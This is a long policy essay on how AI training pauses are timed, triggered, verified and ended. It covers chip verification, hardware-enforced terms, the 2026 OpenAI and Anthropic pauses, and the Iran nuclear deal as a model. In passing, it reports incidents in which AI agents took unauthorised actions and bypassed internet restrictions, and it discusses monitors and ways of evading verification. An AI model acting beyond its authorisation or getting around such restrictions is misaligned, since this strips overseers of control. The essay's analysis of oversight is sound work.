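**What counts as help.** Writing code for the next model plainly counts. It is less clear whether a new model may repair the software that runs the company's computers, grade the answers of a model in training, or produce text that the company stores and trains on after day 14. Anthropic exempts security and safety work if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. This makes sense because the wait is meant for learning about the model, and a capable assistant can speed that up. But some safety work, such as finding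 a better way to catch a model's mistakes, also makes the next model more capable.

Customers and rivals could not detect a breach, because the rule concerns what happens on Anthropic's own machines. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but careful blog post, points out that Amodei lets an evaluator judge what counts as safety work rather than other research, but he doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the model.

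Such a record should be fairly easy to keep. Every request to a model passes through the company's servers, which can log who sent it and when. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has started to confine its most sensitive models to computer clusters with tightly restricted access, so an auditor might need to check only a short list of users. METR's employees inside the company may already be able to see such records. If Anthropic asked METR to confirm after each waiting period that no research team had used the model, the public would not have to rely only on the company's word. An auditor could count the days and the users with near certainty, and would need to use judgment only about the exempted work.

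Critics also dispute whether a wait is enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts think the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. A permanent ban cannot expire too early, but it needs a definition of superintelligence, and checking whether a system meets that definition is harder than checking whether 90 days have passed.

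Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is an argument against a unilateral pause. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. Even if he would, the United States and China would each want proof that the other had stopped.

### Checking that training has stopped

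*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how two governments that distrust each other could check such an agreement, assuming that a cheat would have the money and skill of a powerful state. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures for the harder task of checking a ban on research. The main verification methods have different gaps.

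| Method | What it would detect | What it would miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Chips that leave a declared site | Secret sites, and what the chips are doing | Could start at once if governments allowed access |
| Chips that report their location | Chips that someone has moved to another country | Chips without the feature, or with stolen keys | Needs new or added hardware with better security |
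| Accounts of how each chip spends its time | Large training runs at declared sites | Runs small enough to fit into the unexplained hours | Needs more research and a data centre that both sides trust |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Training spread across many groups | Small models trained within one group | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Resident auditors and AI that reviews code | Banned research at known companies | Secret projects | Auditors have precedents; AI review is less proven |
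| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects with many staff | Small, loyal teams, and research done by AI | Could start now |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Work that breaks the agreed rules | Chips without the processor, and successful tampering | Needs design, testing and installation |

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because a few companies make the chips and data centres are easier to hide. Inspectors would record the chips at the start and then check that they stayed in place. Servers around the world could also check a chip's rough location by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location.

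**Accounting for chip-hours.** Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing what the chips are used for, so a data centre could keep a register of its jobs to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Five months on 100,000 chips is about 365 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so if inspectors can account for 95 percent of them, the remaining 44 million are far too few to train another Astra.

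This margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, a run that reaches the same ability two years later needs only about 41 million chip-hours, and the unexplained 5 percent is enough. Accounts precise enough to verify a six-month pause may therefore be too rough to verify a three-year one.

Inspectors also need to know that the register is accurate. They could rerun parts of randomly chosen jobs to see whether the results match. If 1 percent of the entries are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But the jobs contain trade secrets, so the reruns would have to happen in a data centre that neither side could spy on. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Classifying jobs from outside, for instance by the electricity they use, protects secrets better, but a determined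 state could probably disguise its work.

**Limiting the connections.** A large training run needs thousands of chips to constantly exchange corrections to the model. A model answering questions mostly sends out text, which is very little data. Scher and Thiergart therefore favour dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside.

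Suppose a group produces a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, and so needs an outside connection of 4 megabytes a second. The corrections for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 2 million megabytes, and sending them once over that connection would take almost six days. Training requires thousands of such exchanges. Inspectors would only have to examine the cables and would never see the code. A cheat would do best to make the exchanges rarer and smaller. If the cheat could compress them a hundredfold, each would take less than an hour and a half, so Scher suggests that an agreement may also have to ban research on decentralised training.

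Scher lists whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

This method works better the longer it runs. If a secret project has 20 staff and each has an independent 2 percent chance a year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 18 percent within six months and 98 percent within ten years. The real figures would be lower for a state that screened its staff and threatened their relatives. They would also fall as AI took over more of the research, since visas and rewards would give a company's AI agents no reason to report it. However, Scher notes that inspectors can monitor AI systems far more closely than would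 be acceptable with people.

Inspectors would need to be able to follow up on tips. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse, though no member has ever used this right. For companies that are already known, Scher points to American nuclear power plants, where the regulator has stationed full-time inspectors since 1978.

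A halt in training, even if everyone obeyed it, would not stop the search for better methods, and the first run after the halt could use everything found during it. Scher cites an estimate by Barnett that developers made about half the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. However, many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so researchers need bigger and more visible experiments to be sure of them.

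In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they described needed years of development, though they thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology if governments wanted an agreement badly enough. In autumn 2026 Fithian still described the tools as under development. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want governments to speed up work on verification because an agreement would be impossible without it. A government that expects to need a pause in 2028 therefore has to fund verification well before then.

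### Hardware that enforces a fixed term

All of these methods detect a breach after it begins, but hardware could also prevent one. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could record samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the job the chip's owner had declared, or control which other chips the chip connects to. A sealed case would destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. In 2024 they estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test, after which technicians could add it to existing chips.

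Such a processor would make a fixed term unusually hard to break. A company that promises in January not to train a large model until July can change its mind in April, but it could not act on that change if its chips were unable to connect in large groups before July. Odysseus dealt with time inconsistency the same way when he had himself tied to the mast, and the method works even if nobody trusts the company.

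A designer could make chips that block certain work until the term ends and then allow everything, or chips that run only with a licence that expires unless somebody renews it. If the parties stop cooperating, the first chips lose their restrictions when the term ends, while the licensed chips stop working. The licence is better suited to a danger that may outlast the term, but it gives whoever issues licences the power to shut down a rival's industry. Requiring signatures from both sides would prevent either from unlocking its own chips alone, though each could then also block the other's.

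The chip needs a way to measure time that its owner cannot falsify. A licence could instead cover a fixed number of operations, so the owner could not extend it by setting back a clock. A chip that averages 10^15 operations a second performs about 2.6 × 10^21 in 30 days, so a licence for that number would last a month at full use and longer if the chip was often idle.

A processor can enforce only what it can measure. It could limit the size of a group of chips or the length of a job, but it could not measure whether an experiment was dangerous. Existing chips are another weakness because an owner who wanted to cheat would hold some back from the technicians.

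### A pause of about ten years

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a "hardwired pause". They include Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but lack some of the operations that training needs. The new chips could also block any model that had not passed safety tests.

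Some chips go further and have a single model built into them. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites a Taalas chip that contains a small version of Meta's Llama and, according to the company, produces up to 17,000 tokens a second. The chipmaker AMD bought Taalas in August 2026. Fithian, Holliday and a colleague write in Mint that such chips have limited appeal today because new models soon replace old ones. A pause would remove that drawback, so the commercial loss from a halt would be smaller than it first appears.

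The plan depends on the chip supply chain. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it buys their mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the same idea, argues that sales of $400 million machines are much easier to trace than sales of $40,000 chips. Inspectors could therefore watch a few factories instead of every data centre. They would probably detect new production of training chips, because it would need its own advanced machines, optics and materials.

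Existing chips are the harder problem. The plan needs a near-complete census of them, then monitoring of the kind Scher and Thiergart describe, until inference-only chips replace them. Fithian expects tax and sales records to reveal most of them, because businesses want to deduct the cost of such expensive equipment. That should work for companies, but a government planning to cheat would have no tax reason to report its chips.

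The researchers concede that nobody could detect a small model trained on one computer. But they argue that to go well beyond Astra, a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, while pretending the chips were doing something else. They also say that the length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. The next table shows how strong this effect is, starting from 100,000 chips for a model like Astra.

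| Computation needed each year, compared with the year before | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33,000 | 11,000 |
| 50% | 3,100 | 98 |
| 33% | 410 | 2 |

If efficiency kept improving at the fastest of these rates, a pause of this kind would become ineffective long before ten years were up. Progress would probably slow once researchers could no longer test ideas on a large scale, but no one knows by how much. The plan would therefore be much more effective with limits on research, though these are harder to verify than limits on chips.

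Because the pause depends on a lack of training chips, it would also end slowly. Developers can start training as soon as a six-month promise expires, but after ten years without training chips they would first have to build them, which would give everyone time to notice and respond. The same delay would be a drawback if researchers solved the safety problem in the third year. The proposal leaves room for internationally governed sites where scientists could train models openly, which would relax the halt a little.

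The political obstacles are larger than the technical ones. The researchers studied a pause by both the United States and China, and they assume each wants to stop if it can verify that the other has. They also warn that companies with approved models could become protected monopolies. No government has adopted the plan, and inference-only chips would take time to produce in quantity.

### Choosing the length and the wording

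The periods proposed for AI range from 14 days to ten years, and few are based on an estimate of how long the necessary work will take. Suppose developers need a pause to fix a safety problem, and the work is equally likely to take any length of time up to 24 months.

| Length of pause | Chance that the work is finished in time | Average time spent waiting after it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 0.75 months |
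| 12 months | 50% | 3 months |
| 18 months | 75% | 6.75 months |
| 24 months | 100% | 12 months |

A short pause usually ends too soon, and a long one usually wastes time. A six-month pause may be the better choice if waiting has serious drawbacks, but whoever proposes it should say whether they would rather risk ending too soon or waiting too long.

Dates also affect what people do just before them. If a ban on new training runs takes effect on 1 March, companies have a reason to start every run they can in February. The ban should therefore cover runs in progress, or require developers to declare them in advance. During the ban, developers can write code and collect data for the day it ends, and then quickly make up part of the delay. Deadlines put similar pressure on safety work, since a report due on day 90 will probably be ready that day whether or not the researchers have understood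 the model.

How a pause defines the banned activity matters as much as how long it lasts. Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next model until January 2027, but Mynavi News notes that smaller research projects have continued. A halt that covers only pretraining lets developers keep improving existing models through later training, which is how OpenAI made most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A broader ban on "AI research" would cover later training too, but outsiders would find it much harder to check, and it would also prohibit a lot of harmless work.

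A renewable pause reduces the problem of length. In the example with the 24-month limit, suppose the pause lasts six months and a review extends it by another six whenever the work is unfinished. Developers would always have enough time and would wait only three months on average after finishing. Amodei's legal wait is renewable in this sense, since the agency could lengthen it. Someone must still decide at each review whether the work is finished, so the pause still depends on the hidden condition. But the condition is checked only on a few dates known in advance, so inspectors can prepare and the developer can have its evidence ready. The agreement also has to specify what happens if the reviewers cannot agree, because a developer gains by keeping the evidence unclear if the pause then lapses, but has a reason to show that the work is done if it continues.

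## How training pauses begin and end

A review at a set date is of little use if the developer never promised to stop, and few developers have clearly made that promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the developer commits to halt if it cannot put the required safeguards in place. No developer scored above 50 percent on it, and eight scored 25 percent or less.

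### What the frameworks promise

The scale runs from 0 to 100 percent. A score of 25 percent means a framework covers the point only partly and with few details, and 50 percent means it has a structured approach with important gaps. Firm wording, such as "will" pause, scores higher than discretionary wording, such as "may consider" pausing, because nobody can break a promise to consider something. To score well, a developer would have to commit to pausing development or deployment until it had sufficient controls, which makes both the start and the end of the pause state-contingent.

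The scores measure the text of the frameworks, not what companies do, so a company that ignores its firm promises can outscore a careful company with a vague document. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a threshold set too high to ever be reached could still earn points. The median overall score was only 18 percent, partly because the criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules.

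Anthropic's score is based on version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause that the company has since dropped. So even the best-known promise to pause earned no more than half the available marks.

xAI's framework shows how a trigger can disappear just when it starts to matter. As Stelling and colleagues report, the company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework came out in August without them. xAI broke no promise, since the thresholds were only in a draft, but anyone who had taken the draft as a guide to the company's conduct would have been wrong.

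### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped some of their training several times in 2026.

| What stopped | What set it off | What was to end it | When the public learned of it | Who could check the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level | No stated test | 18 August | OpenAI |
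| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | The same | More evidence from smaller runs and tests | 18 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July | Security criteria for teams moved off their usual work | 31 August | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, until 1 October | An incident on 20 September | A confirmed repair and further testing | Start: by 25 September. End: 23 October | OpenAI |
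| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, from November to January 2027 or later | A decision to require higher standards | The date, plus satisfactory progress | 26 October in part, 30 November in full | Anthropic, and perhaps METR |

OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had ended. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it had used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, but did not give the dates. Such an announcement is a report rather than a commitment, because outsiders learn of the pause too late to rely on it. If readers believe the announcement, it is still some evidence that the company will accept delays.

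The hold on the largest run was a commitment because it was still in force when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead but did not specify how much. It reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the run ten days later. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had obtained that evidence in those ten days or settled for less.

Anthropic paused some AI training in the summer after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The company moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and assigned pretraining researchers to work on safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria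 before returning to its old work. OpenAI restarted its own research in a similar way, one job at a time, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs had yet to meet its new security standard.

Restarting piece by piece makes sense inside a company because managers can check each team or job against a list, but it makes the pause harder for outsiders to follow. The pause doesn't end on a single day, so during the restart the company can truthfully describe itself as either paused or working.

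### Eleven days in September

Press accounts disagree about when OpenAI's next pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident behind it to 2 September, but OpenAI's incident report gives 20 September, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). On 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI disclosed that it had resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune quotes the company as saying this was 11 days after the pause began, which also gives 20 September, so NDTV's date is probably missing a zero.

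The correct start date matters for judging OpenAI. If the pause had begun on 2 September, it would have lasted 29 days, and OpenAI would have waited about three weeks to tell anyone. The full pause may have lasted less than 11 days, because OpenAI first stopped only the affected run and "subsequently" extended the halt to its other most capable models.

OpenAI promised to stay paused until it had "both validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming". Red-teaming is an act, so an auditor could confirm from records that it took place, but the company could meet this condition whatever the testers found. Whether the gap was closed depended on the state of the system, and OpenAI alone judged that. Some press reports shortened the promise to a pause until OpenAI was confident in its safeguards, which would have made the condition depend on the company's own state of mind.

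Training had been running again for 22 days, twice the length of the pause, before the public learned of it. Until then, anyone relying on OpenAI's last statement would have thought the pause was still in force. A pause with a fixed end date can't mislead people in this way. A conditional pause can also avoid this problem if the company promises to announce the restart on the day it happens or, better, a week before. Outsiders could check whether the company kept that promise even if they could not check the safeguards.

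On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would give evaluators a document to read, and a missing document would be a clear breach. But OpenAI called full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in other dangerous industries, an "aspirational north star". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company's safety group and a board committee review its determinations. The committee is somewhat removed from the researchers who want to resume training, but it is still part of the company that made the promise.

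OpenAI has replaced the pause with a narrower restriction and now trains its frontier models without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that this will last until the company feels its safeguards are adequate. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI did not describe the improvements that would justify lifting the restriction. The new commitment therefore has the same weakness as the old one, though it is easier for OpenAI to keep, so the company has less reason to end it early.

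### A delay from a date nobody saw

Anthropic's latest pause will last at least six weeks. The company has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January so that it can guard the weights better and work on alignment. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

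To verify a delay, outsiders need to know when the work would otherwise have started. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date and that nobody will see the day pretraining begins. The first part is harder to answer. METR's employees at Anthropic could perhaps confirm that no large run was under way in December, but they would need older planning documents to show that one would have been under way without the delay.

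The best public evidence that Anthropic delayed training is the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares, which disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits and penalties, which gives outsiders a reason to believe in the delay that a blog post could not. Even Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scornful, believes for this reason that Anthropic rescheduled something. Securities law does much less to verify the end of a pause, since a company can hardly be sued for deciding that it is satisfied enough to resume training.

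It is hard to say how much harm the delay did. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he published his essay. The rise is no evidence that investors feared the delay, but it is also poor evidence that they welcomed it, because Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

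*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic's delay was not due to an incident or a credible concern about one. That is reassuring, but it means the pause does not warn others of a problem, as a conditional pause can. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10 percent chance that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. If the developer would pause 90 percent of the time when they are inadequate and 5 percent of the time when they are adequate, a pause raises that chance to 67 percent, whereas a pause that was going to start on a set date regardless leaves it at 10 percent.

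### Pausing in 2023 or at a threshold

The argument over whether pauses should depend on dates or conditions goes back to the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause. Later that year Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended conditional pauses in an essay titled *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right* (RSP stands for responsible scaling policy). He argued that a workable pause has to specify what would start it and what would allow work to resume. A bare six-month pause specifies neither, and everyone may carry on when it ends. He also thought developers would agree more readily to stop under stated conditions than to stop at once.

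Karnofsky has since argued that a worldwide pause in 2023 would have come too early. Compared with a pause at the point where Anthropic's original policy implied one, researchers would have lost many chances to study more capable models and learn how to make them safe. In his view, the earlier pause would barely have reduced the risk of catastrophe, because the models of the time were not dangerous enough.

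His opponents answer that the later pause never comes. As a model nears a threshold, its developer can call the results ambiguous, read the rule narrowly or rewrite it. Their best example is Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge. Some of them agree that a short pause in 2023 would have achieved little by itself, but they would have supported it because pausing once would make it easier to pause again. One critic would ideally have stopped at about the level of ability he expects in early 2027, but with no worldwide pause in prospect, he thinks the right time is as soon as possible. He would have preferred the effort to go into measures that slow development without relying on tests of a model's abilities, such as liability for harm, licensing or limits on building data centres.

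Karnofsky replies that calls for an immediate pause have not produced one either. Meanwhile, testing models and adding safeguards to match has changed how companies behave, and parts of this approach are now in California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. This argument supports if-then commitments reasonably well as a way to get more testing, but less well as a way to get a pause.

The two sides disagree about how valuable a pause would be at each time and how likely it is to happen. Suppose a month of pause at the threshold is worth three times as much as a month in 2023, because researchers can study the models that matter. The promise of a later pause is then the better choice if its chance of being kept is more than a third of the chance that the early pause would have happened. No major developer agreed to the 2023 letter, so that chance was small, and the conditional promise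 did not need to be very credible to be the better choice. But a promise that its maker can withdraw as the threshold approaches may still not be credible enough.

The pauses of 2026 give some support to both sides. "Never" is too strong, because one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for slowing down in August was evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. But the other reason was an incident, and incidents also prompted Anthropic's summer pause and OpenAI's September pause. In each case the company chose the length and terms itself.

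An incident can be easier for outsiders to verify than a capability threshold as a trigger for a pause. When it harms another company, that company knows about it and has no reason to hide it. But the pause then begins only after at least some of the damage is done. A rule that waits for incidents is tolerable where the first ones are small and useful as warnings, but worthless against a danger whose first instance is a catastrophe.

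Both companies have also made conditional promises that no outsider could test. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so the trigger is the company's own belief. On the same day, OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI's statement included no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

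Amodei's proposed law would take the decision to pause away from the developer. It would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The developer could not rewrite this if-then commitment, but someone would still have to measure the models' capabilities.

A pause that covers several companies needs tools that do not yet exist. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The signatories want the option to gain time but don't specify a date or a threshold for using it.

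### Combining a date with a condition

A pause can end when a date arrives, when a condition holds, or under some combination of the two. Different combinations lead to very different outcomes when something goes wrong. For the earlier example of a pause for safety work that is equally likely to need any length of time up to 24 months, the table gives the chance that the work is finished when the pause ends.

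| The pause ends | If the judge is reliable | If the developer can claim success on the first day | If the judge never certifies success |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 12 months or when the work is done, whichever comes first | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| After 6 months or when the work is done, whichever comes later | 100% | 25% | It never ends |
| When the work is done | 100% | 0% | It never ends |

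Under a "whichever comes first" rule, a pause ends after 12 months or when the developer meets a set condition. This protects the developer, which can resume training early and knows the longest it might have to wait. If the condition is judged reliably, the rule is better than a plain 12-month pause because the developer doesn't have to keep waiting after meeting it. An unreliable judge makes the rule worse than a plain pause, because a mistaken judgment could end the pause before the 12 months are up.

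A pause that lasts until a minimum period has passed or a condition is met, whichever comes later, protects the public for at least the minimum period, even if the condition turns out to be worthless. Anthropic's delay takes this form, with a minimum of six weeks instead of six months. A false claim that the condition has been met could end a purely conditional pause on the first day, but here it gains the developer nothing until the minimum is over. However, the developer has no guarantee that the pause will ever end, which may be why companies offer only short minimums or keep the decision about extending for themselves.

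A halt that lasts until an outsider certifies safety could go on for years under a strict judge or end at once under a lenient one. It helps to give the judge a deadline and to state what happens if the judge misses it. OpenAI uses a rule of this kind on a small scale. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on duty have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they are still discussing the alarm. An outside evaluator could use the logs to check whether the teams kept to the 30 minutes.

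### The Iran nuclear deal

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 combined several of these forms. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, was to check Iran's compliance.

The first large round of sanctions relief depended only on certification. It was due on "Implementation Day", when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken a list of steps, such as removing about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency confirmed this on 16 January 2016, and the sanctions were lifted the same day. The condition worked because inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium.

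The next stage, "Transition Day", combined a date with a condition. It would come eight years after the deal took effect in October 2015, or earlier if the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities. More sanctions were then due to end, and Iran was to seek ratification of a stricter inspection agreement.

Reaching the broader conclusion is much harder than counting centrifuges. Inspectors have to satisfy themselves that a whole country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, which usually takes years. The eight-year limit meant that Iran did not have to depend on a finding that might never come, while the chance of an earlier finding gave it a reason to open its sites.

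The IAEA never reached that conclusion. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and in 2021 it cut back the inspectors' access. United Nations restrictions on Iran's missile programme still expired as scheduled on 18 October 2023, although the condition meant to show Iran's good conduct had not been met. The European Union and Britain kept the sanctions they were due to lift, saying that Iran had broken its side of the deal.

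Anyone could verify the date when the promise fell due, but the parties could still dispute whether one owed performance to another that had broken its own promises. An AI agreement with a "whichever comes first" clause would face the same dispute if a developer obstructed its evaluators for the whole term and then demanded release from its commitment. The agreement could exclude from the term any time when the evaluators lacked the access they were promised, since access is much easier to check than safety.

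Under the deal's "snapback" provision, if a party complained of serious non-performance, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a deadlock would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions in September, though Russia and China disputed that the move was valid. As with OpenAI's 30 minutes, the outcome depended more on what would happen if nobody could agree than on who could prove a breach.

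An exit condition for AI could be worded like either certificate. "Safeguards are adequate" would resemble the broader conclusion, while a list of specific requirements would resemble Implementation Day. Such a list might require that monitoring cover every training run, that a named evaluator test the monitoring for three weeks, and that the developer repair every serious fault the evaluator finds. An inspector could check each item, but a model might still be dangerous after all of them were met.

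### When a minimum period helps

The simple model of a pause shows when a minimum length is worth adding. In that model, society loses 100 from a missed pause and 20 from a needless six-month pause. A needless six-week pause is about a quarter as long, so suppose society loses 5 from it. Suppose also that six months is always enough to repair inadequate safeguards, and that six weeks is enough 60 percent of the time. The table shows the expected loss when the safeguards have a 10 or 30 percent chance of being inadequate.

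| Rule | Loss at 10% | Loss at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 10 | 30 |
| Six-month pause | 18 | 14 |
| Six-week minimum, with an extension that nobody can enforce | 8.5 | 15.5 |
| Six-week minimum, with an extension that works | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| A condition that works, with no minimum | 0 | 0 |

If outsiders can verify the condition perfectly, a minimum pause length only adds needless waiting. If they can't verify it at all, a short minimum of six weeks can be better than nothing even for someone who thinks the danger unlikely, provided that person sees at least a 45 percent chance that six weeks is enough for the repair. Someone who puts the danger at 30 percent needs to see only about a 12 percent chance, but would slightly prefer the six-month pause.

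A minimum pause length can also improve the evidence. Before the pause, outsiders may have only the poor evidence from the earlier example, which limits workable penalties to between 20 and 25. While the developer is paused for the fixed six weeks, evaluators can test the safeguards on site to find out whether the condition is met. If this gives them the good evidence, the range widens to 12.5–100.

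After six weeks of idle chips and advancing rivals, the developer may be keener to resume. Suppose its gain from carrying on has risen from 10 to 18. Penalties from 22.5 to 180 still work with the good evidence, but with the poor evidence the range rises to 36 to 45, so a penalty of 22 that was large enough at the start no longer makes the developer extend the pause. A minimum period that nobody uses for inspection may therefore weaken the promise.

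The inspection has to be completed and published within the minimum pause. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks, which would fit within a six-week minimum, but the public summary appeared 72 days after they finished. On that schedule, Anthropic could resume pretraining in January, and the public would not learn until March whether it had been ready.
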